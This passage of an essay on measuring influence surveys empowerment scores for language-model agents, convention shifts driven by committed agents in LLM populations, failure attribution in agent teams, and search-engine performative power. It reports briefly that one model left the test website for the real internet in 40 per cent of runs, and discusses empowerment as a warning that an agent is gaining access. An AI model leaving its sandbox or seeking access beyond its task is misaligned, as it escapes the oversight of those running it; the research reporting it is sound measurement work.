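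Agents with higher effective empowerment also tended to score better. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and it also lowered rewards.

The results were more mixed in realistic settings. WebArena is a set of working copies of websites, and τ-bench tests agents that use software tools to handle customer service. In the table, a reward counts for less if the agent takes more steps to earn it.

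| Setting | Rank correlation between empowerment and reward |
|---|---|
| WebArena: code hosting, forum, shop administration | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: shopping | None visible |
| WebArena, all four together | 0.39 |
| τ-bench: airline | 1, from three models |
| τ-bench: retail | Reversed |
| τ-bench, both together | 0.71 |

Two unrelated measures would rank three models in the same order one time in six, so the airline result is weak evidence. The models were also from 2024 and 2025. Still, the pooled correlations were higher than those for simpler measures, such as the number of different states an agent visits. In WebArena, the correlations for these simpler measures ranged from −0.04 to 0.16.

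The failures resemble the board of useless switches, in that the models' actions had many different effects that did not help with the task. On the forum, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site for the real internet in 40 per cent of its runs. It reached many different pages, which raised its measured empowerment but did not advance the task. In the retail test, all three models failed nearly every task. The smaller ones invented invalid commands, and because each command produced a different error message, the estimated information passing from actions to outcomes was high.

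The method also doesn't separate the effect of one action from the effects of the agent's later actions. Suppose A's lever is disconnected in the first round and works in the second. A is equally likely to want the cart to go left or right, and pushes the same way both times. The first push doesn't move the cart, but it carries a full bit of information about the final position because A's goal determines both pushes. Song and colleagues gave their agents goals in the same way. This matters little for measuring an agent's total influence, but it matters for claims about which actions were pivotal.

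They made such a claim about logging in. In a modified version of the shop administration site, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o found them in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember one previous step. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. The true value can't be negative, so the estimates for invalid details were off by at least 0.09 bits on average. The gap between the two averages is large enough to be a useful warning that an agent is gaining access to something. An investigator could find out how much the access itself changed by blocking the login in randomly chosen runs.

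Each of these experiments involved a single agent. Song and colleagues note that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over the beliefs and decisions of other agents.

### How few agents can turn a group

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports an experiment on influence over other agents. The researchers put copies of one language model into a group, usually of 24, and repeatedly paired two at random. Each named a letter, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their own last few rounds and didn't know that a group existed. With ten letters to choose from, groups still agreed on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

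The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one of two letters, Q or M, and added committed agents that always named the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn the agreement.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
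| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

For comparison, an earlier experiment with people found a threshold of 25 per cent. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama-3-70B agents had a shorter memory and the researchers ran only three trials for each Llama-3-70B figure instead of ten. All four models are also old, and their thresholds differ so much that they are a poor guide to the thresholds of current models.

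The zero shows why the baseline matters, because groups of Llama-3.1-70B that started on Q switched to M without any committed agents. If the researchers had tested only groups with committed agents, they might have credited those agents with a change that would have happened anyway.

A single agent's control depended on which option the group had settled on. In a group of 48 Llama-3-70B agents that had settled on Q, one agent could move the other 47 to M by insisting on it, or keep the group on Q by going along with them. Being able to choose between these two outcomes gave it one bit of control. Once the group had settled on M, the same agent acting alone had practically no control.

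Thresholds describe groups, and dividing the credit among a group's members raises the same problem as in voting. If overturning M takes six committed agents and there are exactly six, removing any one of them would prevent the switch. Each agent's difference reward therefore equals the whole change, while its Shapley value is one sixth of it. With a seventh committed agent, every difference reward drops to zero.

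Perhaps no individual agent chose the outcome. With no history, Llama-3-70B picked Q slightly more often than M, 2,565 times to 2,435. Yet all 40 groups that started with no history settled on M. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens in Llama-3.1-70B. Its agents almost always kept a letter that had just worked and dropped one that had just failed, but they treated the two letters differently after mixed experiences. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters exchanged, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small differences like this add up as the agents respond to each other. Testing each agent before it interacts with others would miss these differences.

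### Which agent made the team fail?

When a team of language-model agents fails, its developers want to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced automated failure attribution as a research task, along with a benchmark called Who&When. A method for this task takes the record of a failed run and identifies the agent most responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred.

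*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step responsible for a failure as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes it. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the right step. Agent accuracy is much easier to achieve. If three agents each speak ten times, a random guess has one chance in three of naming the right agent and one in 30 of naming the right step. A method can also name the right agent but the wrong step, so high agent accuracy doesn't show that the method identified what caused the failure.

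The definition depends on what would have happened otherwise, which a method that only reads the record does not test. Suppose a planner makes an arithmetic mistake and a programmer later deletes a necessary file. If either error alone would have ruined the task, the failure is overdetermined, like the vote that all three voters supported, but the benchmark's format still requires a single culprit.

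*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length guide, argues that agents are sometimes wrongly blamed for failures. For example, a search tool may return outdated information that leads to a plausible but wrong plan. Another agent then carries out the plan faithfully, and a checker notices the problem too late. The fault may also lie outside the team, since a broken test can make correct work look defective. The guide therefore recommends repeating the same work while changing only the agent, the surrounding software or the environment, to see which change affects the failure. This intervention can help identify the cause when reading a record of the failure isn't enough.

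It also reports how well automated judges agree with people on categories of failure. The best of four judges reached a Cohen's κ of 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But a judge that agrees with human readers may share their mistakes, because both read the same record. Combining several automated judges does not by itself make the result reliable. The guide's advice is to record a case as unresolved if the evidence fits several causes.

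Failure attribution, even when correct, captures only part of an agent's influence. It starts from runs that failed, so it gives no credit to an agent that prevented failures. It also looks for one decisive error, whereas agent-specific effects measure how a change spreads through other agents' later choices.

### People who test their own influence

People also have to work out from their own experience how much they control. In *Humans use forward thinking to exploit social controllability*, Na, Chung and colleagues (2021) concluded that people think ahead to make use of their influence over a partner's later offers.

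A made-up example shows why thinking ahead matters. A partner offers you 5 points. Each time you accept, the next offer drops by one point, but never below 1. Each time you refuse, you get nothing and the next offer rises by one point. Over ten rounds, someone who accepts everything gets 20 points, while someone who refuses five times and then accepts five times gets 40. Both have the same influence over the partner, but the first person looks only at the current round, where accepting always earns more than refusing.

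Behaviour alone doesn't reveal why somebody fails to use their influence. A person who accepts every offer may not have noticed their influence, or may prefer not to exploit it. Refusals are ambiguous too, since people may turn down a low offer simply because it seems unfair. Pairing the same person with a partner whose offers don't depend on the replies would help to distinguish refusals meant to raise later offers from refusals made out of resentment.

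*Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions* examines a harder case, in which people had to separate their own contribution to a shared result from another person's. They explored by deliberately performing worse, a small intervention of the kind an investigator would use. If two people's scores are averaged and you lower yours by 4 points, the average should fall by 2. But if your partner notices and works harder, the average hardly moves, and you may wrongly conclude that you contribute very little.

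### How far a search engine steers clicks

Companies that run large websites can intervene on millions of people at once. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much such a firm can change what its users do:

$$P=\max_f\ \frac1n\sum_{u=1}^{n}\mathbb E\,d\big(z_f(u),\,z(u)\big)$$

Here n is the number of users, z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the firm took action f, and d is the size of the difference between the two. The formula averages d over all users for each action, then takes the largest average. The baseline is whatever the firm is doing now.

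If A currently doesn't push the cart and B is idle, A's performative power over one round is one step. This holds both on a calm day and in a random wind, as long as the comparison of pushing with not pushing uses the same gusts. A random wind greatly reduces A's control but doesn't change how far a push moves the cart, so performative power measures influence rather than control.

Because performative power is a maximum over the actions a firm could take, the effect of any single action is a lower bound on it. An investigator therefore doesn't have to find the action with the largest effect or know what the firm wants. Hardt and colleagues developed the measure for competition law, where regulators struggle to define the markets in which digital platforms compete.

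In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much the arrangement of search results can affect what users click. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged results before the user saw them. It chose an arrangement at random for each search and reused it if the user repeated the search. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay to notice. Over five months, 85 volunteers produced 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

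| Change on Google | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| First result swapped with second | First result's share falls from 43% to 24% |
| First result swapped with third | First result's share falls by 27 percentage points |
| Second result swapped with third | Second result loses 39% of its clicks |
| First result moved down one place, with adverts and shopping boxes added | First result loses 66% of its clicks |

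(The last row covers only searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3 per cent of the total.)

The swap separates the effect of a result's position from the effect of its quality. Without it, the top result's 43 per cent share of clicks might only mean that Google puts the most useful result first. In every arrangement, the result placed first got the most clicks on average, so position matters. Quality matters too, since Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top than the other results did there.

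The average change of 19 percentage points is also a lower bound on performative power because opposite changes among users cancel out in the average. If a swap made half of all users 20 points more likely to click a result and the other half 20 points less likely, the average change would be zero, but the formula would give 20 points.

This is stronger evidence than an estimate of mutual information from a log. Random assignment rules out hidden drivers, and if a swap has no effect, the measured difference is zero on average. A mutual-information estimate would still have an upward error under random assignment, because that error comes from the size of the table. With only 100 searches in each group, and treating searches as independent, the typical error in the measured difference would be about 6.5 percentage points, a third of the measured effect.

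Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show how to turn the result into a share of another company's traffic. Suppose a shopping site gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, and 70 per cent of those arrive while it is among the top two results. If changes to the page can take away about 53 per cent of clicks in those positions, Google can redirect 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent, of the site's visitors. The first two figures are assumptions, and Google may redirect less than it could.

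The researchers had approached the volunteers personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. However, the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a fall of two places.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment assumes one search doesn't affect the next. The lower bound in *Performative Prediction* (2023) holds only under the same condition, that the people or searches in the study don't interfere with each other. Small, occasional swaps probably meet this condition, and early testers gave no sign of noticing them. A permanent change might violate it, because users could learn to scroll further down and websites could redesign their pages or buy more adverts. In causal-game terms, the swaps were interventions that nobody had a chance to adapt to.

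Users can also leave. The Commission's case included an experiment on Bing that stopped after a week because larger changes had made the results noticeably worse. In a theoretical model by Hardt and colleagues, competition between even two firms can reduce a firm's performative power to zero if their services are perfect substitutes. The browser experiment measured what happens to searches already typed into Google, so it can't show how many people would go elsewhere if Google ranked its results worse for months.
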